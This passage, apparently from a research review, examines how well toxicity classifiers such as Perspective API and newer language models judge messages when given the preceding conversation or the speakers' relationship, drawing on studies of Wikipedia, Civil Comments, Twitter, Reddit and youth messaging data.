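
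*HateDay* found that academic datasets greatly overestimate how well classifiers work on random samples of real posts. One likely reason is that hate is rare in real posts. If a classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, its precision is 94% when half the posts are hateful, but only 14% when 1% are. Classifiers also did better on kinds of hate whose targets academic datasets covered in line with their real prevalence, while the amount of training resources did not have the same effect.

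This is a good reason to prefer Perspective API to the academic models in that test, but weak evidence of validity. Hartmann and colleagues, whose team includes Tonneau, describe the tool's absolute performance there as very poor. They also list *HateDay* among the studies that use attributes such as identity attack, rather than the toxicity score, as a proxy for hate speech. Its results are therefore of little use for judging the score that Jurgens and colleagues tested.

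### What a fair baseline report should contain

Readers can judge a Perspective API baseline fairly if the researchers report six things:

- **Threshold:** the cutoff and how the researchers chose it. A cutoff tuned on the test items flatters the tool, while a borrowed one may handicap it.
- **Date:** when they queried the service, since users have no version number to cite.
- **Base rate:** without it, readers can't tell whether a precision of 42% is good or bad.
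- **Flag rate:** this can change greatly with the kind of text, as with the German tweets that Nogara and colleagues studied.
- **Threshold curve:** recall, precision and false positive rate at every threshold, so that readers can see whether a different cutoff would have helped.
- **Random baseline:** the result of flagging the same number of items at random.

The random baseline needs no simulation. If the tool flags F of N items and the base rate is b, random flagging finds bF inappropriate items on average, with a standard deviation of

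√(F × b × (1 − b) × (N − F) / (N − 1)).

For the relationship messages, the standard deviation is about 7 correct flags, so the tool's shortfall of three could easily be due to chance.

Researchers should also print both definitions, and the same standard should apply to whatever replaces Perspective API. Hartmann and colleagues say that anyone who judges toxicity with a language model should disclose its settings and instructions. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* nearly meets this standard. It prints the instructions and gives the exact model version, the run date (23 May 2026), the number of tweets per request and the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary.

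The simplest way to provide the threshold curve is to publish the score and label of every test item. Readers can then draw the curve and try any cutoff. Researchers testing Perspective API have to save those scores before the service closes.

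## Does showing the classifier the preceding conversation help?

Showing a classifier the previous message helps a little in some tests and not at all in others. It affects human labelers more, especially in places where abuse is common. Researchers have tried adding this kind of context most often, probably because online threads record who replied to what but seldom how the two people know each other.

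Researchers use the term "parent" for the message that a comment replies to. In the usual experiment, some annotators see only the comment, and others also see its parent. Bhat and colleagues similarly showed their annotators the previous email.

### Wikipedia comments with and without the parent

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, took 250 random comments from Wikipedia's talk pages and gave them to two separate groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the parent and the title of the discussion. Three people in each group rated each comment, and the team averaged their ratings into one label. The published totals imply these counts:

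| | Toxic with parent | Not toxic with parent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic without parent | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Not toxic without parent | 9 | 230 | 239 |
| Total | 16 | 234 | 250 |

The label changed for 13 comments. These were only 5.2% of all the comments, but 13 of the 20 that were labeled toxic in at least one condition. A classifier that perfectly reproduced the text-only group's labels would be right about 95% of the comments, yet it would find only 7 of the 16 that were toxic in context, a recall of 44%. The counts are very small, though, and two groups of three raters would have disagreed about some comments even if both had seen the same thing.

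To test classifiers, the team collected labels for another 20,000 comments, half of them rated with the parent and half without. They trained several models, some of which also received the parent, and tested them all on comments rated in context. None of the ways of adding the parent consistently improved the results. Perspective API, which the team could not retrain, had an AUC of 0.79 on the comment alone and 0.82 when they joined the parent's text to it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

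This is weak evidence that showing the parent comment doesn't help. Only 151 of the 10,000 comments rated in context were toxic, so each test set had about 30 toxic comments and each training set about 90. A model would have had perhaps a few dozen examples to learn from about how a parent comment changes the meaning of a reply.

### Measuring context sensitivity

Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, followed this up with 10,000 random posts from Civil Comments. About ten people had already rated each post without its parent, and the team had five more rate it with the parent. They define the context sensitivity of a post p as

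δ(p) = s_oc(p) − s_ic(p),

where s_oc is the share of raters who called the post toxic out of context and s_ic is the share who did so in context. A positive δ means that the parent made the post seem less toxic. "Keep the hell out" looks hostile, for example, until the reader learns that the parent asked for the title of a "hell out" movie.

The score stayed the same for 66.1% of posts, fell in context for 24.3% and rose for 9.6%. These figures exaggerate the effect of context, because a post that one rater in ten called toxic can't get the same score from five raters. When the team reduced the scores to toxic or not toxic, only 5.3% of the labels changed, almost the same share as on Wikipedia. Context mostly lowered the ratings here, whereas on Wikipedia it raised them. Xenos and colleagues describe the two results as consistent, which is true only of how rare the changes were.

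The team then compared Perspective's scores with the in-context ratings. Attaching the parent post made no visible difference over all posts, but it clearly reduced the average error among posts where δ was at least 0.2 in either direction. The error still grew with context sensitivity, with or without the parent.

Some of that growth follows from the definition. Jigsaw trained Perspective on ratings that people gave without context. Even if the tool predicted those ratings perfectly, its error on each post would equal the size of δ, so its error would still grow with sensitivity and would average at least 0.4 on posts with a sensitivity of at least 0.4.

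The improvement from attaching the parent is also hard to interpret. Most posts whose ratings changed seemed less toxic in context, so anything that lowered their scores, including padding them with harmless text, would tend to reduce the error. Attaching a random post instead of the real parent would show how much of the improvement came from the conversation.

### Attaching the parent to the text

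Perspective API has no way to mark where the parent comment ends and the reply begins, so it scores the two as one longer text. If somebody answers a string of insults with "I'm sorry you feel that way", the insults can raise the score of the polite reply, while a harmless parent can lower the score of an abusive reply. The tool was trained on isolated comments, where every word belongs to the comment being scored, so it had no examples of one person's words changing the meaning of another's.

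The length of the parent comment may also matter. Parent comments in the Civil Comments study averaged 69 words, or roughly 400 characters. If the tool scores only the first 501 characters, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues mention, placing the parent comment first could leave much of the reply unscored.

A model trained on pairs of messages can learn to treat the parent and the reply differently, but it needs enough pairs in which the parent matters. To find such pairs, Xenos and colleagues trained a version of BERT to predict a post's context sensitivity from the post alone. They used it to pick 250 posts from the two million in Civil Comments, and 39.6% of these were context-sensitive, compared with 17.2% of 250 random posts. (Both shares are well above 5.3% because a post counted here if its score changed enough, even if its label stayed the same.) A site could use such a model to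 decide when its moderators need to read the parent.

### Tweets and counterspeech

Context changed more labels in a study of Twitter. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) had crowd workers label 8,018 tweets with the preceding tweets in view. About three months later, the same pool of workers labeled them without context. Workers labeled 18% of the tweets abusive without context and 10% with it.

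Much of the drop involved swearing. The correlation between a tweet containing a swear word and being labelled abusive was 0.77 without context and 0.39 with it. People who saw only the tweet apparently made the same mistake Perspective API makes when it flags friendly profanity.

Menini and colleagues also found fewer abusive tweets where the preceding conversation was longer. Workers who read the context called 12% of tweets abusive after one preceding tweet and 6% after six or more. Reading more explains only part of this difference, because the longer conversations were milder to begin with. Without context, workers had called 20% of the first group abusive and 14% of the second.

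The team's classifiers did worse on the in-context labels. BERT's F1 for abusive tweets was 0.83 when it was trained and tested on the text-only labels, and at best 0.57 when it was given the preceding tweets and trained and tested on the in-context labels. The two scores are for different labels, and the in-context labels are harder to predict, so the lower score does not mean that context confused the model. A classifier that reproduced the text-only labels perfectly would flag 1,472 tweets, of which at most 800 were abusive in context, so its precision on the in-context labels could not exceed 54%.

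The largest effect comes from work on counterspeech, meaning replies that oppose hate. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, collected 6,846 pairs of Reddit comments and asked crowd workers whether each reply was hate, counterspeech or neutral. Seeing the parent comment changed 38.3% of the judgements. For instance, "You're a sick person" looked like hate on its own but like counterspeech after a crude remark about incest. Context is almost part of the definition here, since a reply is counterspeech only if it responds to hate.

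The gain for classifiers was much smaller. A text-only model had an average F1 of 0.58, and a model that also received the parent had 0.61. With extra training data, the figures were 0.61 and 0.64. Yu and colleagues report a significant improvement over the basic text-only model only for versions that had both the parent and extra training, so that improvement cannot be attributed to the parent alone. Other counterspeech studies have also found that the preceding discussion improves performance, according to *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026).

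### Why the studies disagree

The share of labels that changed depends heavily on how the researchers chose the posts.

| Posts | How researchers chose them | Labels that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | At random | 5.2% |
| Civil Comments posts | At random | 5.3% |
| Tweets | From a collection with a lot of abuse | At least 8.4% |
| Reddit comments | A hate word in the comment or its parent | 38.3% |

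Most randomly sampled comments are so plainly harmless that no parent comment could make them toxic. A search for hate words skips these and finds comments that could be an attack, a joke or an objection to someone else's attack, and the parent comment can show which. Pavlopoulos and colleagues warn that context may matter more in particular kinds of conversation than in a random sample.

Sampling may also explain the direction. In a collection full of swearing, many tweets can turn out to be acceptable once annotators see the context. Most of the Wikipedia comments are polite, so context is more likely to reveal sarcasm. Sampling probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Yu and colleagues used three labels instead of two, so labels could change in more ways. Their annotators also disagreed a fair amount, so two groups shown the same comments would have labelled some of them differently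 anyway.

The low and high figures are therefore compatible. A site can use the random samples to estimate how many of its comments need context. The selected samples are a better guide to how often context matters among comments that might be abusive, and even the 250 Wikipedia comments suggest that it often does.

### Newer models and ToxiREX

Adding context has continued to give mixed results. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which general context often had little effect or made classifiers worse, and others in which context raised F1 by two to six points.

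How a model receives the conversation seems to be part of the explanation. Nouri, Cointet and Clavel (2025), in *Graphically Speaking*, used Reddit comments from 16 forums known for abuse, whose annotators had read the whole thread and said that context was crucial for about a third of the abusive comments. The team compared three approaches:

| Input | F1 | Correct when context was crucial | Correct otherwise |
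|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.745 | 70.7% | 81.7% |
| Earlier comments joined to the text | 0.742 | 70.8% | 82.3% |
| Network of replies | 0.762 | 74.1% | 84.2% |

In the third approach, each comment is a point in a network, linked to the comment it answers. The model passes information along the links one step at a time, learning how much weight to give each linked comment. Three steps worked best, though not significantly better than two, four or five. In one thread, the model needed three steps to connect the reply "No u" to the homophobic insult that started the exchange.

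Joining the texts did not improve the results, while the network gained 3.4 percentage points on comments that needed context. But it also gained 2.5 points on comments that didn't, so part of its advantage may come from something other than resolving ambiguous replies. For example, it might have learned that a comment in a hostile thread is more likely to be hostile.

*Context Matters* (Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains from adding information about the parent tweet, but its labels came from Perspective API. Since the tool scored each reply without its parent, the parent could not have affected any label. Some of the added features also describe the reply itself, including its length and how negative it sounds. The gains therefore can't show that context corrects Perspective's mistakes.

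*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) introduces a dataset of the same name, built from Reddit threads in six languages. Three annotators per language read each thread and judged nearly 3,000 comments, recording what each toxic comment implied and about whom. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, received the same threads without any training on the dataset. Its F1 for toxicity, averaged over toxic and non-toxic comments, was 0.74 in English and 0.77 across all languages, compared with about 0.5 for random guesses that match how often each label occurs.

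This shows that a general language model can read a thread and judge its comments moderately well, but not that the thread helped, because Schouten and colleagues did not test GPT-4o on the comments alone. They had also used GPT-4o to choose the threads, keeping only the tenth or so that it labelled toxic. This left out threads whose toxicity it missed entirely, which probably inflates its recall. Even so, when the team closely examined 47 English comments that annotators agreed had a toxic implication, they saw that GPT-4o had found none in 14 of them. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better.

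### Conversation and relationship

A previous message can hint at the relationship between two users. Menini and colleagues describe a tweet that uses "bitches" and seems abusive until the reader sees the parent tweet, in which another user jokes about giving up the word. They write that the two are "probably friends", but the conversation alone can't confirm it.

Seeing the preceding conversation sometimes makes judgments less accurate. One commenter in the Civil Comments study wrote "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale" in reply to "Oh Don you are soooo predictable." Only 37% of raters who saw the reply alone called it toxic, compared with 80% of those who also saw the parent comment, presumably because the reply then looked like part of a quarrel. If Don and Chuckie are old friends who enjoy teasing each other, the raters who saw only the reply judged it more accurately.

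The error bound for context-blind classifiers still applies to a classifier that sees the parent message, but it is lower when that message reveals the speakers' relationship. Suppose a remark is appropriate from a friend but not from a boss, and comes equally often from each. Without context, the classifier is wrong half the time. If the parent message reveals the relationship in 40% of cases and gives no clue in the other 60%, the minimum error falls from 50% to 30%. To reduce it further, the classifier would need to know who is speaking. A grandparent and an employee could both answer "I finally bought a house" with "You're so grown up now!", and the exchange alone would not show which of them had replied.

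None of these experiments varied or recorded the relationship between participants. The comments come from public sites where most people are probably strangers, and ToxiREX records only whether the target is the writer, another participant or somebody outside the conversation. The small gains from adding the parent comment are therefore no evidence of how much knowing the relationship would help.

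The preceding conversation and the speakers' relationship can also complement each other. For example, knowing that two people are siblings doesn't reveal whether "You are so dumb" follows a bad pun or a failed exam. Jurgens and colleagues' annotators disagreed early on about what some messages meant, and seeing the previous message might have settled some of these disagreements.

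## Do models that are told the relationship do better?

Models given the relationship along with the message do much better than Perspective API on the messages that Jurgens and colleagues collected, but they still do badly on messages between friends. Much of the improvement may come simply from knowing that some relationships have stricter standards than others. Most of the direct evidence comes from language models that are several years old.

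### Training on the message and the relationship

Jurgens and colleagues trained six language models on 9,107 of their annotators' judgements. The largest, flan-t5-xl, has three billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They gave it the relationship as the social setting, quoted the message, and asked for a yes or no on whether the message would be inappropriate in that setting. The same message can therefore get different answers for a boss speaking to a direct report and for two siblings.

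Flan-t5-xl, the model that also judged the film dialogue, had the best F1 on the test set, 0.698 averaged over five runs. The other five models scored between 0.656 and 0.669. Size made little difference, since MiniLM, which scored lowest, was only 0.042 below flan-t5-xl with about a ninetieth as many parameters (33 million). All six models beat the F1 of 0.61 that flagging everything would give at the reconstructed base rate of 43.6%.

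The comparison with Perspective API does not isolate the effect of telling a model the relationship. The trained models learned from the same annotators whose judgements they had to predict, while Perspective API learned from strangers' ratings of online comments. Training the same model on the messages alone would show how much the relationship information helps, but Jurgens and colleagues do not report doing this.

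Their figures do allow a rough check of how well the relationship alone predicts whether a message is inappropriate. In 22 of the 49 relationships, annotators found at least 40% of the training messages inappropriate. A rule could flag every message in those 22 relationships and no others, without using the text.

| Method | What it uses | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API at 0.7 | Message | 10% | 10% |
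| The 22-relationship rule | Relationship | 65% | 29% |
| flan-t5-xl | Both | 74% | 29% |

The rule was scored on the same training data that determined which relationships to flag, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new messages. Even so, most of flan-t5-xl's advantage over Perspective API could come from learning that bosses, teachers and strangers have to be careful what they say. That would be the crudest form of a separate threshold for each relationship. The further nine points of recall would then depend on reading the message too.

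A false positive rate of 29% would also be far too high for most uses. At these rates, if 5% of the messages in a workplace chat were inappropriate, flan-t5-xl would flag 31% of all messages, and only 12% of its flags would be correct. It would probably do better in practice, because ordinary chat contains many plainly harmless messages and the test set contains few. Jurgens and colleagues suggest using such a model to pick out messages for a person to review.

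### Trouble with friends

flan-t5-xl's results differ greatly between relationships. The last column of this table gives the F1 from flagging every message, assuming that the share of inappropriate messages is the same in the test set as in the training data.

| Speaker | Inappropriate in training | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boss | 72% | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
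| Colleague | 50% | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Doctor | 47% | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Grandparent | 39% | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Childhood friend | 23% | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Old friend | 22% | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Cousin | 19% | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The model separates a doctor's acceptable remarks from the inappropriate ones very well. Its high F1 for bosses is less impressive, because flagging everything a boss says would score almost as high. For childhood friends, its flags were correct less often than random flags would be. It also scored only 0.13 for friends and 0.18 for best friends.

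These scores are rough because the test set has only about 40 items per relationship. For example, a model would get the precision and recall reported for friends if it flagged eight messages and only one of them was among the seven that were inappropriate. But the same weakness appears across several close relationships, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

Jurgens and colleagues attribute the problem to the complicated norms of close relationships, such as the line between teasing a sibling and hurting them. They suggest that more training data would help, although friends and siblings already have more examples than most relationships. Another possible reason is that annotators found few messages in these relationships inappropriate, so the model had few inappropriate examples to learn from. Best friends have 364 training judgements, the most of any relationship, but fewer than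 a tenth are "inappropriate".

A relationship label may also carry too little information. The label "doctor and patient" rules out most personal topics, but "friends" doesn't indicate which subjects the two people joke about and which ones hurt.

### Relationships missing from the training data

To test whether flan-t5-xl could apply what it had learned to new relationships, the team retrained it with one of the eight categories left out. It did poorly on family messages when the family category was left out, and on social messages when the social category, which runs from best friends to complete strangers, was left out. The remaining categories still included comparable relationships. For example, teachers have power over students much as parents have power over children, but training on teacher-student messages did little to help the model classify parent-child messages.

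Performance improved on three categories when the team left them out of the training data: organizational relationships, professional roles, and fans and their heroes. Jurgens and colleagues think this is because people in these relationships mostly discuss a narrow range of topics. A model may have already learned from general text to associate doctors with illness and landlords with rent, so it can treat anything off topic as inappropriate. F1 tends to be higher for categories with more inappropriate messages, such as work relationships, so the comparison is slightly unfair to families.

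This matters for any real system, because the 49 relationships do not cover everybody. Jurgens and colleagues note that their list leaves out customers and pastors, for example. A model might handle messages between a customer and a shop assistant, which are mostly about the purchase, but messages between a stepmother and her adult stepson would probably be harder.

### Can judgements about relationships reveal condescension?

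Jurgens and colleagues also tried the relationship model on messages with no recorded relationship. They reasoned that they could learn about a message from how judgements of it vary across relationships. A teacher can ask a student "Do you need help writing that?", but the same question may sound rude from a student to a teacher. A message that is acceptable only from somebody with higher status may be condescending from an equal.

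They ran flan-t5-xl on each message once for every relationship, producing a list of yes-or-no judgements. A simple statistical model then predicted from this list alone whether the message was condescending. The messages came from TalkDown, Wang and Potts's collection of Reddit comments. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for condescending and non-condescending messages.

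| Method | Balanced data | Imbalanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship judgements | 0.708 | 0.624 |
| BERT-large, trained on the text | 0.654 | 0.684 |
| Random labels | 0.500 | 0.371 |

The relationship judgements did better than the larger text model when half the messages were condescending, but worse on the imbalanced data, which is the better guide to ordinary conversation. A classifier that never flags anything scores 0.488 on that data, which implies that only about one message in twenty is condescending.

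A similar test on politeness was less successful. The relationship judgements classified 69% of Wikipedia requests correctly, compared with 80% for a model that only counts words and 87% for people. Jurgens and colleagues point out that the impolite half of that dataset consists of the least polite requests, many of which may be acceptable in most relationships.

Neither test shows that including the actual relationship in the input helps, because the final classifier never receives it. The tests do support the idea that a score computed without context can improve if it draws on judgements about relationships instead of toxicity ratings.

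### Messages that young people find hurtful

*Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the study that comes closest to real relationships. Over 15 days, 66 people in China aged 13 to 21 submitted messages they had received and found toxic, and recorded whether each sender was a family member, partner, friend, acquaintance, stranger or somebody else. Three of the researchers, all adults, then kept only the 1,794 messages that they themselves considered harmless.

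The participants also read texts from two public datasets that adults had labelled nontoxic, which added another 3,298 examples. The final dataset has 5,092 messages that adults had judged harmless, although the statistical analysis includes only 3,588 toxic ones. Only 654 of the 5,092 came from family, partners, friends or acquaintances, including 46 from partners.

Li and colleagues report that participants were less likely to consider a message toxic if it came from a partner, friend or acquaintance than from a stranger. A comment on how somebody plays a game might be a joke from a friend but seem impolite from a stranger. The summary of the results includes family among the people whose remarks young people tolerate, but the analysis found no significant effect for family.

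This finding is hard to reconcile with how the study chose its messages. Li and colleagues took the nontoxic messages from the public datasets and counted everything in those datasets as coming from strangers. By that description, every message from a friend in the analysis was toxic, so friends' messages should look more toxic than strangers', not less. Either the description is incomplete or the result is wrong. The finding may still be true, since it agrees with earlier research on young people's private messages.

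A second finding avoids this problem because it concerns only messages that participants considered toxic. They rated these messages as riskier when they knew the sender, and family was the only source significantly linked to the highest risk level, for messages that are dangerous and cause harm. Li and colleagues suggest that young people find it worse when a relative belittles them, with comments such as "You're too sensitive, you can't handle a bit of criticism", because they expect support from their families.

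The source of the messages probably doesn't explain the result. All the remarks from people the participants knew came from messages the participants had received and submitted, whereas most strangers' remarks came from the public datasets. A message can feel more dangerous when it is addressed to the reader, which might have affected the ratings, but participants gave the highest risk rating to 8% of the messages they had submitted and 7% of those from the public datasets.

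If both findings hold, closeness makes a remark less likely to hurt but makes the hurt worse when it happens. A system that only became more lenient as people grew closer would then miss some of the most harmful messages.

### What speaker and listener details added

Perspective API had an accuracy of 0.440 on these messages at a threshold of 0.7. Li and colleagues also report a precision of 0.438, a recall of 0.505 and an F1 of 0.276. These can't all be scores for the toxic class, because that precision and recall would give an F1 of 0.47.

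Judging from its scores, Perspective API seems to have flagged almost none of the test messages. Results for another classifier imply that about 57% of the messages were toxic, so flagging none would give an accuracy of 0.43, almost the same as Perspective API's. If its recall of 0.505 is the average of separate recalls for toxic and nontoxic messages, it caught about 2% of the toxic messages and wrongly flagged about 1% of the others. The reported precision does not fit this explanation exactly.

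This result is unsurprising because adults had judged all the messages harmless, and Perspective API was trained on labels from raters who were presumably adults too.

Li and colleagues then tested five language models with three prompts. The first included only the message and Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. The second added that the recipient was between 13 and 21. The third included the recipient's age and gender and the sender's relationship to them, along with an explanation that young people's judgements depend on these details, on message length and on features such as pronouns.

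| Model | Message only | With age group | With all details |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | 63.5% | 64.1% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 63.4% | 67.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.6% | Not reported | 59.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 54.0% | 59.7% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1 | 49.5% | 57.4% | 57.2% |

Giving the models the full details raised their accuracy by 0.9 to 11.8 percentage points. The third prompt added several details at once, and Li and colleagues did not test them separately, so the gain cannot all be attributed to the relationship. For Llama-3.1, giving the age group alone helped slightly more than giving the full details. The models' accuracy was also low to begin with, since flagging every message would have been right about 57% of the time.

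The details also made some models overestimate risk. With the details included, GLM-4 placed 1,275 low-risk toxic messages in a higher risk category, up from 1,170, and rated 275 medium-risk messages as high-risk, up from 175. Qwen2.5's accuracy in rating risk fell from 28.4% to 13.5%.

### The history between two people

Relationships of the same type can have very different histories. In an example from *Words Like Knives* (Shen, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025), a mother tells her daughter, "You should spend more time at home with me." The mother could be expressing grief or trying to control her daughter, depending on what has happened between them.

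Shen and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 5,772 conversations between friends, relatives and romantic partners, along with two backstories for each. One backstory made a chosen character's behaviour easier to understand, and the other made it look worse. The team then asked 91 crowd workers to read 120 of the conversations with one backstory or the other and rate how harmful each remark would be to the listener.

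When workers had the negative backstory, they rated the same remarks by the character as more harmful by 0.23 standard deviations, which is a small effect. They also rated the character's communication overall as worse, by 0.55 standard deviations.

Language models varied in how well they used the same information. The table shows their F1 scores, in per cent, for predicting the workers' ratings of how problematic each remark was.

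| Model | Backstory | Remark only | With conversation | With conversation and backstory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Positive | 43.6 | 46.0 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o | Negative | 41.6 | 43.0 | 45.6 |
| LLaMA-4 | Positive | 42.7 | 48.1 | 49.4 |
| LLaMA-4 | Negative | 43.8 | 52.8 | 37.4 |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | Positive | 42.7 | 46.0 | 46.5 |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | Negative | 42.1 | 45.3 | 37.4 |

The backstory helped GPT-4o a little, but a negative one made the other two models much worse, and both scored lower than they had with the remark alone. They may have given the backstory too much weight, judging the character instead of the remark and flagging harmless things said by somebody with a bad record.

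The conversations are artificial, and the workers had to imagine how the listener would feel. The workers agreed only moderately on how problematic a remark was (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.34 and 0.44), so some of the models' errors are probably on remarks that people would disagree about too.

### What newer models can do

Nobody appears to have published results for the relationship test on a 2026 language model. Such models may do far better than flan-t5-xl, a model from 2022, but existing benchmarks for them measure only related skills.

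One of these is the ability to pick up a group's unwritten rules. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tests eight models on this with 38 invented group chats, most 20 to 30 messages long. In each chat, the members follow a rule that nobody states, such as answering yes-or-no questions with only "yes" or "no", or responding to bad news with practical advice instead of sympathy. The model writes the next message, and another model judges whether the message follows the rule.

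In the ordinary condition, the prompt contained only a request for the next message. A second prompt also included a note that the conversation might contain a repeated pattern or norm.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to expect a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |

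With the hint, the two best models followed the local rule in more than 80% of chats. They must have been able to find the rule in the transcript, but they usually didn't apply it unless the prompt mentioned norms. If this carries over to moderation, telling a model that the speaker is the listener's boss may not be enough without also telling it to consider how that affects the message.

Scores under the ordinary prompt are low partly because Winiarek and colleagues removed every chat in which an earlier Gemini model followed the rule without having seen any examples of it. The test has only 38 chats, so the margins of error are wide, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's best result could be anywhere from roughly 71% to 95%. A person who checked 100 of the judge's verdicts agreed with 85 of them, and the judge was usually stricter when the two disagreed.

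Writing a suitable reply is also a different task from judging someone else's message. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested 14 models in both roles and found that many were considerably better at judging. For example, a model might recognise that an answer fails to correct a false assumption in a question, yet give the same kind of answer itself. The tasks involved assumptions and logic, not offence, but the results are a reason to think that *LoSoNA* could underestimate how well models would moderate.

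*APRiL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a gap in the same direction with social situations. It has 2,196 scenarios in Chinese, of which 447 concern roles and power. Across all the models tested, analyses of the scenarios averaged 68 out of 100 and replies averaged 27. The two scores use different marking schemes, so the size of the gap means little. But the best analysis score, 84, suggests that a recent model can recognise most of what matters in a written scene, including who has power over whom. The analyses were weakest on what the people involved knew, wanted and worried about, which often decides whether a remark will hurt.

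### Moderation by written policy

Some newer moderation models take their definition of a violation from the prompt. The operator writes a policy in ordinary language and includes it in the prompt, and the model checks the message against it. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma work this way, and both have openly available weights. Perspective API learned its definition from ratings, so Jigsaw would need new ratings to change it.

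*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) includes prompts for a general language model to judge a reply in context. One contains Perspective's definition of toxicity, the earlier comment and a yes-or-no question about the reply. Another adds that addressing someone as "you" is not toxic in itself. An operator can try to correct a known fault by adding one such sentence, without collecting new training data.

None of these prompts includes the relationship between the two people. A company could write a policy that forbids managers from commenting on employees' looks but allows friends to comment on each other's. The model could apply it only if the prompt also identified the speaker as a manager and the listener as an employee. Without that information, the model lacks the same context as Perspective API and has the same minimum error, however clearly the company writes the policy.

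To judge the kinds of messages in the relationship dataset, a policy model would need at least:

- the relationship and its direction
- any other relationship between the two people, such as a friendship outside work
- whether other people can see the message
- what to do when some of this is unknown.

Hartmann and colleagues recommend that any successor to Perspective API accept the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation as input. If any of these details are missing, they want the tool to report that instead of giving a score as if the details did not matter. A moderator who learns that a score assumes the speaker and target are strangers can then treat it with caution.

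Hartmann and colleagues also warn that whoever writes a policy prompt chooses the definition, and that operators track changes to prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked changes to its models. Two companies could both report using Llama Guard while enforcing quite different rules.

### Finding out who is speaking to whom

Platforms often don't know what relationship their users have with each other. Even an employer's chart of who manages whom doesn't show which colleagues are also close friends or used to date.

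A platform could try to infer the relationship from how people talk. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 26 models and panels of people could tell from 20-second clips of conversations between 96 pairs whether the speakers knew each other or had just met. The best model was about as accurate as the human panel, but the strongest models tended to answer "stranger" too often. *Dyship* (2026), which studies how the sound of a conversation reveals the relationship, reports that models did better with audio than with a transcript, but text moderation has no audio to use.

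In the training data of Jurgens and colleagues, annotators found 64% of messages between complete strangers inappropriate, compared with about 10% of those between friends. A system that tended to mistake friends for strangers would therefore flag much of their banter, as Perspective API already does. Even a perfect answer to the question in *FriendBench* would only show whether two people know each other, not whether one is the other's boss or brother.

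Asking users to declare their relationships would be more accurate but would intrude on their privacy. A record of who is dating whom, who is having an affair or who no longer speaks to a parent could do serious harm if it leaked or if an employer or government demanded it. Hartmann and colleagues name privacy and funding as the two constraints on any successor. They note that the extra data would concern the people who receive the most abuse, who would also have the most to lose from exposure.

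Details about the speaker can also make a model's judgments prejudiced. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) gave models the same jokes while swapping the identities of the speaker and the listener, then asked whether the speaker meant well. The models' answers changed with the identities, especially when a joke targeted an identity trait. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because a joke about a group can mean something different when a member of the group tells it. But a moderation system that received users' ethnicity or religion could treat one group's jokes as malicious and another's as harmless. Limiting the input to the relationship, such as colleague or cousin, would reduce that risk.

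A model could also be told the relationship and still apply the wrong culture's norms. Bangla has three words for "you", and the choice depends on respect and closeness. *Apni* is formal, *tumi* is familiar, and *tui* suits close friends, siblings and children. In *BANGLASOCIALBENCH* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026), twelve models chose the right form between 46% and 81% of the time. They were often too formal, particularly when an older person addressed a younger one. A moderation model with the same tendency might treat an aunt's affectionate *tui* as disrespect.

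A company with offices in several countries would need to decide whose norms apply when a manager in one country writes to an employee in another. More training data can't settle that, because the manager and the employee may disagree about what is polite.

Jurgens and colleagues warn that people could misuse a model that is told the relationship by running their own messages through it and sending only the hurtful ones that it labels acceptable. Perspective API can be misused in the same way, but a model that takes relationships into account would help a harasser find remarks suited to a particular victim.

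### Asking the recipient

The person who receives a message usually knows the relationship, its history and what the two people normally joke about, so a platform that asks the recipient doesn't have to collect this information. Li and colleagues' study shows why asking can help, since all 1,794 messages its participants submitted had seemed harmless to the adults who reviewed them. But the study kept only messages on which participants and reviewers disagreed, so it can't show how often outsiders miss something hurtful.

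Recipients may also correct a bias in the models. Shen and colleagues found that language models consistently overestimate how good a message will make the listener feel. They compared the models' estimates with those of crowd workers, who were also guessing, so a test with real recipients might show a larger or smaller overestimate.

A user's report comes too late to prevent the first hurtful message, but it can affect later ones. A user could turn off warnings about swearing from one friend and hide remarks about their looks from one colleague. The platform would still learn something about the relationship, but only what the user chose to reveal.

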